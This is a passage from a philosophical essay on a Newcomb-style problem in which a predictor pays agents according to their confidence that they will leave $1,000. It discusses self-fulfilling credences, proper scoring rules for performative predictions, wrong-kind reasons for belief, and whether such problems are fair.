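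Reaber is more permissive. He argues that conditionalization can't always tell an agent which fixed point to choose, because what the agent should expect may depend on how they will react to the evidence, which is what the rule is supposed to determine. Accuracy favors the fixed points farthest from 0.5, but he finds it implausible that rationality requires agents to prefer extreme credences. Past experience can matter too, since someone who has always ended up at the middle fixed point should expect to end up there again. He suspects that there is no informative general answer to which fixed point is rational.

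On Reaber's reading, the philosopher David Velleman holds something close to the view that people may choose between beliefs that would each make themselves true. His critics reply that a rational belief must be based on evidence. Reaber leans toward Velleman, asking what purpose the critics' rule would serve here, since following it makes beliefs no more accurate or reliable. To show how natural the permissive view can become, he imagines that the king of Mars makes you his advisor. Every morning you read a prisoner's file, and the king then has the prisoner executed with a probability equal to your credence that he will be executed. At first you would probably try to guess the outcome, but after many mornings you might come to think of yourself as deciding it.

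Carr and Reaber also disagree about fixed points that are hard to find. Carr imagines learning that any credence you adopt will be 0.5 away from the chance, except for 0.79, which will match it. On Reaber's view, 0.79 is the only rational credence. Carr denies that the evidence supports it. Both claims are plausible if they concern different times. Before you settle on a credence, nothing you know indicates that the chance is 79%. Once you know that your credence is 0.79, your evidence implies that the chance is 79%. The definition of a deluded belief takes into account the effects of holding the belief, so neither this credence nor Ben's sudden certainty is deluded, although one can still question how Ben became certain.

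In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman treats an intention as a kind of belief, an expectation of acting that helps to bring the act about. If he is right, most people go through something like the Martian advisor's mornings whenever they make up their minds, and f slopes steeply upward for ordinary choices. Ann is then unusual, because her expectation of leaving the money has no effect on whether she leaves it. One could say that she predicts she will leave it without having decided to.

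### Predicting a choice while still making it

This discussion assumes that Ben has a self-credence, but some philosophers deny that an agent should have credences about a choice they are still making. If they are right, a predictor who reads Ben's mind while he deliberates may not find a self-credence there.

Their best-known argument is about betting. What people will pay for a bet usually reflects their credence that they will win it. Suppose the predictor has already filled Ben's box, and someone offers him a bet that pays $5,000 if he leaves the $1,000. He can buy the bet and leave the money, or refuse the bet and take the money, so he should pay up to $4,000. That is 80% of the prize, which suggests a credence of 0.8. If the bet paid $10,000, he should pay up to $9,000, which suggests 0.9, and if it paid $2,000, he should pay up to $1,000, which suggests 0.5. None of these numbers depends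 on his record of 20%, because he can make himself win.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, draws the stronger conclusion that agents should not have credences about their current options that also serve as betting rates. If Ben prefers to take the $1,000, he should be willing to pay up to $100 for a bet that pays $100 if he takes it, since he can buy the bet and then take the money. If his betting rate is his credence, he must be certain that he will take the money. But Levi holds that people who are deliberating must regard each of their options as a serious possibility. If Ben were certain that he would take the money, leaving it would not be an option, and a theory of choice would have nothing to rule out.

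Wlodek Rabinowicz objected to this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), saying that being prepared to take a bet together with an action doesn't mean being prepared to take the bet on its own. Levi answers that while Ben is deliberating there is no bet on its own, because he controls the outcome. This seems right, but it mainly shows that bets are a poor way to measure someone's expectations about acts they control. The person may still have those expectations.

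Wolfgang Spohn argues that an agent's credences about which option they will choose are useless for choosing. To compare two options, an agent needs to know how likely each outcome is given each option, but not how likely they are to choose either one. This holds even for Ben, whose self-credence greatly affects what he gets. But an agent can still have a credence that is useless for making a choice. Levi accepts this, saying that agents can have such credences while deliberating but that the credences play no role in the deliberation.

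Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, bases a similar ban on a comparison with logical paradoxes. In one of his puzzles, Adam can take one box with $10 or two boxes with $10 each, and a perfectly reliable reasoner promises him $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box seems irrational, so it should earn the bonus. But the bonus would make taking one box rational, and then it would not earn the bonus. Gaifman's solution is that an agent's reasons for choosing an option must not refer to the choosing itself, unless the point is to signal something to somebody else. Adam should therefore ignore the offer and take both boxes, for $20. An agent's estimate of how likely they are to choose an option also refers to the choosing, so Gaifman excludes it from deliberation.

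He allows for an apparent exception. A person who estimates the probability of their own pending decision can be treated as having handed it to a partner who acts on feeling and whose habits they know well. This fits Ben, who talks about himself much as he might talk about a colleague when he says there is a 20% chance he will leave the money.

Others reject the ban altogether. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues that gaps in an agent's credences would cause trouble throughout probability theory. In one of his examples, quoted in Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. He also finds it odd that onlookers are allowed to predict his choice when he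 isn't, even though he has better evidence.

Liu and Price think such gaps are harmless. They imagine a Miss Marple who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she doesn't yet have a new credence. On their view, a deliberating agent is in much the same position, and part of the dispute is about what to call a credence. One could say that Marple still has her old credence, marked as under review. But a predictor that pays $10,000 for each hundredth needs a rule specifying whether a credence under review counts, because the payment depends on it.

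Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, defends the more ambitious claim that people can be certain what they will decide and still have to decide it. She distinguishes the question of whether you will do something, which you answer with evidence, from the question of whether to do it, which you answer with reasons for and against. In one of her examples, a close friend whose judgment you trust is confident that you will adopt a child. You are sure you will, but you haven't yet decided to, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. You don't need to forget the prediction to come to see them that way.

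According to Hieronymi, deliberation is pointless when you think the outcome doesn't depend on your decision, which is different from being certain of the outcome. Someone with a 30% chance of developing an incurable genetic disease can't change the outcome by deliberating, even though it is uncertain. The person who will adopt is certain of the outcome, but it still depends entirely on their decision. This answers Levi's requirement that every option be a serious possibility, since an option can be open in the sense relevant to deliberation without being likely. The adoption example is also familiar from ordinary life, so a rule that forbids it is hard to accept.

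If that is right, Ben can consider whether to leave the $1,000 while being 20% confident that he will. A predictor who wants to avoid the dispute can read Ben's mind the night before, when he isn't deliberating. Levi doesn't object to predictions made then.

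## Can a penalty for error make the agent's own credence safe to use?

The simplest way to make self-deception less profitable is to check the agent's credence against the agent's choice. The predictor still reads Ann's or Ben's self-credence beforehand, but it then checks whether they leave the $1,000 and deducts money if their credence was far off.

### A bonus with a penalty

Let c be the agent's credence that it will leave the $1,000, and let p be the actual chance that it will. Let y be 1 if the agent leaves the money and 0 if it takes it. Suppose the predictor pays

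Bc − k(c − y)²,

where B is the bonus for complete confidence and k sets how heavy the penalty is. Averaging over the two possible acts gives an expected payment of

Bc − k(c − p)² − kp(1 − p).

Raising c increases the bonus at a rate of B and the penalty at a rate of 2k(c − p). The bonus minus the penalty is therefore greatest at c = p + B/(2k), or at c = 1 if that figure is above 1.

With B = $1,000,000 and k = $5,000,000, Ben's most profitable credence is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Without the penalty it was 1, so the exaggeration is much smaller, but it still earns him $50,000. Making k ten times larger reduces the exaggeration to 0.01, but no finite k removes it. A larger k also increases the last term, which is a charge for being unpredictable that Ben pays even if his credence is perfectly accurate. This charge is $800,000 when k is $5,000,000, and $8,000,000 when k is ten times that.

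Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a similar pattern for experts whose forecasts pull the chance of an event toward the forecast. These experts earn a standard accuracy score but risk a fine if an audit shows that they misreported the original chance. Suppose the original chance is 0.2 and a forecast moves it halfway to the forecast value. By Chan's formula, the most profitable forecast is 0.05 when the fine is 1 unit and 0.185 when it is 10 units, and it never quite reaches 0.2, however large the fine. Chan's solution is to pay a flat salary, so that only the fine depends on the forecast. For Ben, this would mean setting B to zero. His best credence would then be exactly 0.2, but the predictor would no longer reward anyone for being sure that they will leave the money.

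### A rule that favors accuracy

A scoring rule is a formula that pays for a credence according to whether the proposition turns out true. It is proper if a credence equal to the actual chance always has the highest expected payment, and strictly proper if every other credence has a lower one. The bonus with a penalty is not proper. However, there are strictly proper rules that pay more to people who are surer, provided they are right to be. One of them pays

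2Bc − Bc² if the agent leaves the money, and −Bc² if the agent takes it.

The expected payment is

p(2Bc − Bc²) − (1 − p)Bc² = 2Bpc − Bc² = Bp² − B(c − p)².

The last form shows that the payment is greatest at c = p, where it equals Bp², and that an error reduces it by B times the square of the error. With B still at $1,000,000, Ben expects $40,000. Ann leaves the money as often as Ben does, but her error of 0.75 costs her $562,500, so she loses $522,500 on average. Someone who leaves the money 95% of the time, and knows it, expects $902,500. These sums exclude the $1,000.

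Ann also expects $902,500, because she calculates with her own credence. The rule removes Ben's incentive to become deluded, but someone already deluded won't expect the loss.

The general theorem behind such rules goes back to work by John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery 2005; journal version 2007) gave it a rigorous form. For a yes-or-no question, let G(p) be what an accurate agent should expect to earn when the event's chance is p. The curve G must be convex, meaning that it never bends downward. If G′ is its slope and c is the agent's credence, the rule pays G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c) if the event happens and G(c) − cG′(c) if it doesn't. The expected payment is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at c. If the curve bends upward throughout, each tangent lies below it except where they touch,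 so the expected payment is highest when c = p. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule has this form. Choosing G(p) = Bp² gives the rule above.

The theorem also rules out some natural ideas, such as having accurate agents expect a share p of the million, as in the proportional version of Newcomb's problem. G would then be a straight line, which is its own tangent everywhere, so the formula would pay $1,000,000 for leaving the money and nothing for taking it, whatever the agent believes. A strictly proper rule with the same endpoints has to pay less than the proportional share between them, which is why Ben gets $40,000 instead of $200,000.

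Gneiting and Raftery also warn against paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. If Ben received $1,000,000 × c for leaving the money and $1,000,000 × (1 − c) for taking it, his accurate credence of 0.2 would earn him $680,000 on average, but a credence of 0 would earn him $800,000.

### The payment changes the choice

The proper rule equals By − B(c − y)². The predictor now pays a million dollars for the act of leaving the $1,000, rather than for the belief that one will leave it, and then subtracts a penalty for error.

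The predictor records Ben's credence before he chooses and pays him after he acts, so leaving the $1,000 causes his payment to rise by 2Bc. This increase is more than $1,000 whenever c is above 0.0005, and at Ben's credence of 0.20 it is $400,000. CDT, EDT and FDT therefore all recommend leaving the $1,000, and the game is no longer Newcomb's problem.

Ben's record is also no longer a good guide to what he will do, since it comes from cases where leaving the money caused no gain. If he responds to the new incentive, he will always leave it. His credence of 0.20 is then far too low, and he receives $360,000. If he foresees this, he can be certain that he will leave the money, and he will be right and receive the full million. The rule then has the same effect as the contract he could have signed with a friend. Someone who is certain that they will take the money is also right, because at c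 = 0 leaving it gains nothing.

No other strictly proper rule avoids this problem. The difference between the payments for leaving and taking the money is G′(c), the slope of the curve, and under a strictly proper rule that slope always rises with c, so it can't be zero at more than one credence. Even the pure penalty −B(c − y)² gives Ben $600,000 more for taking the money than for leaving it, because he expected to take it. The predictor could use stakes too small to affect the choice. With B at $400, leaving the money never adds more than $800 to Ben's payment, but an accurate Ben earns only $16 for his credence.

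Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied this kind of payment for workers who declare in advance when they will take a photograph. One worker prefers daytime if it is sunny and night if it rains, and is indifferent if it is cloudy. She plans to flip a coin on cloudy days, which gives an 80% chance of daytime. Once she declares 80%, a strictly proper rule pays her more for working in the daytime, so she no longer wants to flip the coin. She does better by declaring 90% and working in the daytime whenever it is cloudy. Oka and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper rule, a worker's most profitable declaration always matches what she will then want to do, and that no other kind of rule guarantees this for every worker. They accept that the payment may lead her to choose an act she would otherwise like less, and show that her resulting loss is at most the maximum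 reward. That limit is reassuring when the reward is small, but Ben's reward is up to a thousand times the sum he is choosing whether to take.

The predictor could preserve Newcomb's problem by paying in advance, using its own estimate of p. It would put 2Bpc − Bc² in the box before Ben chooses, so his choice couldn't affect the amount. But a predictor that can estimate p doesn't need Ben's credence, because it could base the payment on that estimate alone.

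### When confidence changes the outcome

The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that forecasters can't influence what they forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes an explicit 1956 statement of this assumption. Oka's workers do influence the outcome, but only by choosing it. They can settle on a plan before deciding what to declare, and the truthful declaration then always pays best. Ann may not be able to separate her plan from her declaration if her confidence directly affects her behavior.

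Suppose her chance of leaving the money is 0.1 + 0.8c, as in the earlier case where confidence helps somewhat, and ignore the effect of the payment on her choice. The only fixed point, and so the only accurate credence, is 0.5. Under the proper rule, her expected payment is B(0.2c + 0.6c²), which rises until c reaches 1. That payment is $250,000 at 0.5, $731,500 at Ann's 0.95, and $800,000 at certainty. If she were certain, she would leave the money only 90% of the time, but the penalty for that error is just $10,000, so she would again gain by deceiving herself.

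The distortion is smaller when the agent's credence has less influence on its choice. If an agent with credence c has a 0.15 + 0.25c chance of leaving the money, the fixed point is 0.2. The most profitable credence is 0.3, and an agent who holds it leaves the money 22.5% of the time.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this is a general problem. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases with a single fixed point in which some other forecast earns more. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. With two possible outcomes, as in Ann's case, some rules make the remaining error as small as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the stakes under such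 rules are very uneven. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake on accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no such rules exist.

One problem is that ordinary accuracy scores reward predictability. The expected quadratic penalty for having credence c in an event with probability p is (c − p)² plus p(1 − p). The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, and a forecaster who can influence the event can reduce it. In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen gives the example of Sony, a student who can't bring himself to prepare for a course once he is very confident that he will do badly. Marxen thinks he should have a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly, which has an expected penalty of 0.25. Certainty that he will do badly has an expected penalty of almost 0, because it nearly guarantees that he will. 0.5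 may not be the right credence, since a student who holds it isn't very pessimistic and will probably prepare, but the example still shows how someone can improve their accuracy score by giving up.

Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, concludes that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in such settings if they make some chances easier to forecast than others. As one remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only the error, which the predictor has to estimate from repeated trials. If Ann held her credence of 0.95 on ten occasions and left the money on two of them, the raw squared error would be 0.5625. Subtracting 0.2 × 0.8/9, or about 0.018, corrects for chance variation and leaves about 0.545. This estimate is right on average with as few as two trials. When the chance is 0.1 + 0.8c, only a credence of 0.5 avoids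 a penalty. But the method treats all accurate people alike, whether they usually leave the money or usually take it. If the predictor adds a bonus for confidence, people can again gain by exaggerating.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) uses competition to remove the reward for predictability. One example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For some patients, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster who wants a good accuracy score should predict exactly 70% for them, because they then get no extra care and the forecast is off by only 20 percentage points.

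Hudson would ask two or more forecasters what will happen under each option, and reward each with their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Steering the hospital toward a more predictable option would then raise everyone's accuracy score equally, so nobody's reward would increase. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are stable under this scheme and allow the decision maker to pick the best option. Among scoring rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only such zero-sum rules can achieve this. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true chances.

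The scheme would pay Ann her own score minus that of a second forecaster who also predicts whether she will leave the money. This works if her confidence has only a weak effect on the chance that she leaves it. When that chance is 0.15 + 0.25c and the second forecaster says 0.2, her best credence is 0.2 again. The scheme fails when the effect is stronger and the chance is 0.1 + 0.8c. If the second forecaster says 0.5, Ann's credence of 0.95 raises the chance to 0.86, which makes the other forecast much worse than hers and earns her $121,500. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that forecasts stop affecting the outcome once the decision maker has chosen an option.

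Even where the scheme works, two accurate forecasters tie, so Ann earns nothing for being sure. Hudson's formula does allow an extra payment that depends only on what the other forecasters say. The predictor could use it to pay Ann $1,000,000 times the second forecaster's credence, but that would reward her for someone else's confidence, as would the proposal to use the ideal credence.

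## Does being paid for a belief show that the belief is rational?

Ann's credence earns her $750,000 more than Ben's earns him. If good reasoning is supposed to help people get what they want, it may seem odd to call hers the worse belief. The money might count in favor of her belief, only in favor of doing something to acquire such a belief, or in favor of neither. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since the 1970s, because people who take one box in Newcomb's problem also end up richer than those who take both.

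### Reasons to believe and reasons to want to believe

Ann's record is evidence about whether she will leave the $1,000, but the payment isn't, because it rises with her confidence whatever she goes on to do. Philosophers call a consideration like the payment the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Derek Parfit and Christian Piller suggested that the right kind of reason concerns the object of the belief, here whether Ann will leave the money, while the wrong kind concerns the state of having the belief.

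Suppose an onlooker, Ben, knows about Ann's record and her payment. The record should make him doubt that she will leave the money, and the payment gives him no reason to expect that she will. Ann is considering the same question as Ben, so it would be strange if the payment were evidence for her but not for him.

The best-known example is Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward will be infinite if God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the reward gives Pascal no reason to believe in God, only a reason to try to get himself to believe. It calls this a strong claim and adds that one can distinguish the two kinds of reason without accepting it.

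Some philosophers think that practical benefits are reasons for belief. Susanna Rinard argues that people who deny this would also have to deny that we have reasons for anything we do indirectly. For example, we can't be outside just by deciding to be, because we first have to walk through a door, but good weather still seems to be a reason to be outside. Critics reply that good weather may only be a reason to go outside. Whoever is right, Ann's credence of 0.95 is still deluded, because the money isn't evidence even if it is a reason for her to have that credence.

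Ann never decided to acquire her credence, so the money can't justify a decision of hers either. But Ben could decide to acquire his. Suppose that before the predictor reads his mind, someone offers him a pill that will raise his self-credence to 0.95 without changing what he does. Taking it would cause the predictor to add $750,000 to his box, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking it at any price below that. Ben's decision to take the pill would be rational, even though it would give him an irrational belief.

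If unsupported beliefs can be so profitable, what is good about supported ones? Allan Gibbard considers this question in *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007). He argues that wanting to be close to the truth isn't enough to explain their value, because some ways of measuring closeness would lead people to prefer credences other than their own. The payment that made Ben prefer a credence of 0 to his accurate 0.20 used such a measure. Gibbard's explanation is that credences have "guidance value", meaning that they help people who act on them choose well.

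For example, suppose someone offers Ann a ticket that pays $10 if she leaves the $1,000, which is too little to affect whether she leaves it. A computer picks a random price between $0 and $10, and she buys the ticket if the price is below $10 times her credence. If p is the chance that she leaves the money and c is her credence, her expected gain is

10pc − 5c²,

which is greatest when c = p. With a credence of 0.20, she would gain 20 cents per offer on average. With her actual credence of 0.95, she buys too many expensive tickets and loses about $2.61. The formula is the same as that of the strictly proper scoring rule considered earlier, with B set at $5, although nobody designed these offers to reward accuracy.

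### Can a predictor reward irrationality?

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, defended CDT against the complaint that its followers end up poor in Newcomb's problem. They replied that if a good predictor richly rewards the people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, gave much the same answer to one-boxers who taunted two-boxers with that question. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

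Gibbard and Harper also imagined a version in which people see what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find a million dollars, and only 100 of these take the extra thousand. The others say that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. They are irrational according to both CDT and EDT, because they already know they have the million. Ben is in a similar position if he knows his self-credence, since he then knows what is in his box.

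Lewis concluded, with regret, that followers of EDT can consistently deny that a predictor can reward irrationality, and he called the dispute a standoff. Suppose a predictor announces that it will fill the box if it expects someone to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is a strong sign that the box is full, so EDT recommends it. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational, so the box is always empty and EDT recommends taking the $1,000. Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so followers of EDT can conclude that this problem can't exist.

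There is no such standoff over Ann. A predictor's announcement that it pays people to be more confident than their evidence allows doesn't improve their evidence. Followers of EDT and CDT can equally accept this, because the two theories disagree about which acts are rational, not about what Ann's record shows. So Gibbard and Harper's moral, though disputed for Newcomb's problem, is clearly true for Ann's, provided that her confidence doesn't affect what she does.

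Yudkowsky and Soares think that "the problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation of a theory's success only when something else shows that the theory is flawed. Without that condition, it would be too easy to dismiss any awkward success. The rule of picking acts alphabetically does badly in most problems, so its success in a problem designed to reward it doesn't show that it is rational. Whether one-boxing is rational is what the two sides dispute, so two-boxers can't explain the one-boxers' wealth by assuming that one-boxing is irrational. Ann's credence, by contrast, is independently flawed, because it conflicts with her record and loses her money on the tickets.

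Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also objects to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. Newcomb's predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, and a predictor that paid for predicted irrationality would pose a quite different problem. Similarly, Ann's predictor pays for confidence whether or not it is deluded, since it would put the same $950,000 in the box of someone who leaves the money 95% of the time and knows it.

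### Good dispositions and bad acts

The philosopher David Gauthier took the success of one-boxers more seriously. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if no other would give its owner better expected results, and that acting on a rational disposition is also rational. Under a parallel rule for beliefs, a credence would be rational if no other disposition to believe would give its owner better expected results, so Ann's would be rational.

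Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts an example from Parfit's argument against Gauthier. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbor Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe does so, but later takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore threats at any cost. Tom then leaves him alone until one day he threatens Joe again by mistake. Joe ignores the threat, and they both die. Chappell concludes that it was good for Joe to have the disposition, but disastrous to act on it.

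Gauthier later retreated to the view that following a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never adopted the plan. That would presumably let Joe shine the shoes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede less. In one of their examples, a blackmailer who rarely misjudges people threatens to cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000. If people who would refuse face such threats by mistake only 0.09% of the time, refusing costs them $900 on average, while people who would pay always face the threat and lose $1,000. Under FDT, the victim should therefore refuse even after receiving the threat, which many people will find as hard to accept as Joe's death.

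Chappell also imagines a reward for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument, which is close to Ann's case. Commenters replied that such examples are irrelevant to decision theory because the outcomes in them depend on how people think, not on what they would do. This is a fair reply to the fallacy example and would also apply to Ann's case. It doesn't apply to Joe's case, where Tom leaves Joe alone because of what Joe would do.

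According to Chappell's post, two-boxers want to have the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor looks, and then to surprise everyone by taking both boxes. This differs from the common claim that they envy the one-boxer's choice. Ann does something like this by accident, since she has the confidence of someone who leaves the money, but she usually takes it.

### Green skies and hitchhikers

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of the work on FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) writes that causal decision theorists see Newcomb's problem as no different from a case in which a superintelligence pays people to believe that the sky is green. If they are right, one-boxers are in the same position as Ann, and both get rich by giving up some of their rationality.

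Yudkowsky replies that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the sort of decision a person makes. He calls such problems "decision-determined". A single table could list the expected payoff of each decision for everyone, so a person can choose the decision with the best payoff. No such table is possible for the bribe about the sky, because people who make all the same decisions may still have different beliefs about its color. Ann's problem has the same defect, because the row for people who leave the money a fifth of the time would have to list $950,800 for Ann and $200,800 for Ben.

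A critic could accept this difference and still think that both problems are artificial. Decision-making is useful because it lets people pick acts with good effects, and a predictor that reacts to it in advance adds an effect unrelated to that purpose. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's example of a hitchhiker stranded in a desert. A driver would rescue him for payment, but the hitchhiker can pay only after they reach town, and his face shows whether he will keep his promise. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and the payment is $100. A selfish driver cares only about whether he will get his $100, not whether the hitchhiker is rational, so it is natural for him to respond to the predicted act.

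Suppose that the hitchhiker is Ann, who is 95% confident that she will pay but pays only 20% of the time. A driver who trusts her confidence expects to make $75 (0.95 × $100 − $20), but on average he breaks even. Yudkowsky says that a hitchhiker might well wish to believe falsely that he will pay, but that if people could do this, a wise driver would ignore their beliefs about themselves and look for other signs.

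This explains why many people would have their own reasons to reward predicted acts, but would usually care about someone's self-credence only as a sign of how that person will act. Rewards for confidence need not be rare, though. The employers in the persuasion experiment relied partly on how confident the candidates seemed because they couldn't see the candidates' test results.

### Drawing the line between fair and unfair problems

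Ann and Ben's problem is unfair by the standard introduced earlier, which Yudkowsky also uses in *Fair problem class*. Some people doubt that fair and unfair problems really differ, because a predictor can't observe a future act and has to examine something that already exists, such as the agent's brain. The forum post *The Dick Kick'em Paradox* supports this doubt with the example of a mind reader who kicks everyone who believes in a particular decision theory. Such a mind reader could make any theory look bad. The poster argues that Newcomb's predictor likewise pays people for their beliefs, because it scans their minds and sets the money before they act, so their later acts can't cause the payment.

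Commenters answered that the predictor cares about beliefs only insofar as they affect what people do. Someone who one-boxes because they hate touching transparent boxes still gets the million. One commenter said the police may reasonably arrest someone who makes death threats, because of what he might do next, but would be wrong to arrest someone who hands out leaflets criticizing the government, even though both have so far only spoken.

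The commenters have the better argument. The poster is right that a prediction must be based on earlier facts about the agent, but the predictor uses those facts as evidence and doesn't pay for them. We can tell evidence from what is paid for by changing the agent's beliefs while keeping their future acts the same. In Newcomb's problem, a competent predictor would still pay the same amount, but Ann would lose $750,000 if her credence fell to 0.20 and she went on acting as before.

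The distinction is less clear when the predictor is less competent. Suppose it wants to pay for the chance that Ann leaves the money, but estimates that chance by weighting her self-credence at 10% and her record at 90%. Its estimate is then 0.275, so she gets $75,000 more than Ben because of a belief that doesn't affect her behavior. Most real judges of character probably make errors like this, so fairness may be a matter of degree.

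Payoffs that depend only on acts can also be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine punishing everyone who acts as a copy of one particular agent does. That agent can never escape the punishment, though others can by acting differently. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a general method for correcting such cases, and a forum participant who looked for a formal definition of a fair problem couldn't find one.

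Others question the need for a category of unfair problems. In one discussion, a participant suggested that people call a problem unfair when they are willing for their decision theory to do badly in it. No theory can do well everywhere, and doing badly in situations that never arise does no harm. Another participant thought it would be better to look for a theory that does well in the situations people are likely to face. On this view, it matters how many predictors pay for self-confidence. If many did, it would be sensible to raise children to be overconfident, even though they would be wrong about themselves.

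### Comparing only agents with accurate beliefs

Greene has a more systematic reason for setting some cases aside. On the success-first view, a decision theory is better if the people who use it do better, and decision problems are thought experiments for testing this. As in a medical trial, one has to control for other factors that might affect the results. Greene would stipulate that everyone's credences match the objective chances, since it would be absurd to count it against a flu treatment that it doesn't help patients who wrongly believe they have the flu. He also excludes problems that specify the reward in terms of the agent's decision theory.

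The second condition doesn't exclude Ann's problem, because the predictor looks at her credence, not her theory. The first condition removes the difference between her and Ben, since an accurate Ann would have a credence of 0.20 and receive what he does. If all agents are accurate, those who always leave the money get $1,000,000 and those who always take it get $1,000, just as if a competent predictor had paid for their predicted acts. Yudkowsky and Soares also require accurate beliefs when they compare decision theories in fair problems. Among accurate agents, the payoff here depends only on behavior, so the problem is unfair only because it includes agents who are wrong about themselves.

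The success-first view would then favor a theory that recommends leaving the $1,000, even though CDT and EDT both recommend taking it once the agent knows what is in the box. Greene discusses one such theory, Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", in which agents settle on the best plan beforehand and then stick to it. If Ben can do this, he can be certain, correctly, that he will leave the money. The theory doesn't help agents who learn about the predictor only after it has acted, and the toxin puzzle gives reason to doubt that Ben could sincerely resolve to leave the money.

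### Equal opportunities

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells argues that success shows who chose well only if everyone had the same opportunities. In his "Bluecomb" problem, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who have blue eyes and nothing for everyone else. Blue has blue eyes and takes only the opaque box each month, while Green has green eyes and takes both boxes. Blue becomes far richer, even though he leaves $1,000 behind every month and Green couldn't have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way, with some feature of the brain in place of eye color.

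Ahmed disputes this defense of two-boxing. He compares Newcomb's problem with Frankfurt cases, in which a person does something of their own accord while someone else stands by, ready to make them do it if they are about to decide otherwise. He argues that anyone who excuses two-boxers on the grounds that they lacked an opportunity must also say that certain opportunities exist in Frankfurt cases.

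Wells also offers a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities and followers of EDT still end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill, and people can take the box for free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has set a light based on both the contents of the box and its prediction of whether the person will pay. Once people have seen the light, whether it is on or off, paying is evidence that the box contains the check, so EDT recommends paying. Followers of EDT foresee this, so they pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. They lose $1,000 a month on average, while followers of CDT look at the light, take the box for free and gain $1,000. Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers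 of CDT in each.

Wells's general point doesn't depend on who is right about that example. Ann had $950,000 in her box before she chose and Ben had $200,000, so their wealth isn't evidence of how well they chose. Credences, unlike eye color, are partly under people's control, so one could object that Ben had the same opportunity as Ann and didn't use it. That might count against something he did earlier, such as turning down the pill, but not against his credence.

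The $10 tickets are a fairer way to compare their credences, because Ann and Ben can buy them at the same prices and have the same chance of winning. After 1,000 offers, Ben will have gained about $200 and Ann will have lost about $2,600, and this time the difference is due to the quality of their beliefs.

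## What changes if the reward follows a perfectly rational agent's credence?

Ann gets more than Ben because the predictor pays each of them according to their own credence. Suppose it pays according to the ideal credence instead, so that x is how sure a perfectly rational agent in the same situation would be that the $1,000 will stay on the table. Ann's 0.95 and Ben's 0.20 are then no longer in the formula, and the pill that would have added $750,000 to Ben's box by raising his self-credence adds nothing.

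But "in the same situation" is ambiguous. The perfectly rational agent could be a judging agent that has the evidence about Ann and estimates what she will do. Or it could be a substitute agent that takes her place in front of the sealed box and estimates what it will do itself. The two agents can have very different credences.

### A rational judge of Ann

A judging agent sees that Ann has left the $1,000 in 20% of such cases and that the next case is no different, so its credence that she will leave it is 0.2. (How much else it should know about her is a separate question.) Her box therefore holds $200,000. She takes the $1,000 four times out of five, which adds an average of $800, so her expected payoff is $200,800. Ben has the same record, so his expected payoff is the same.

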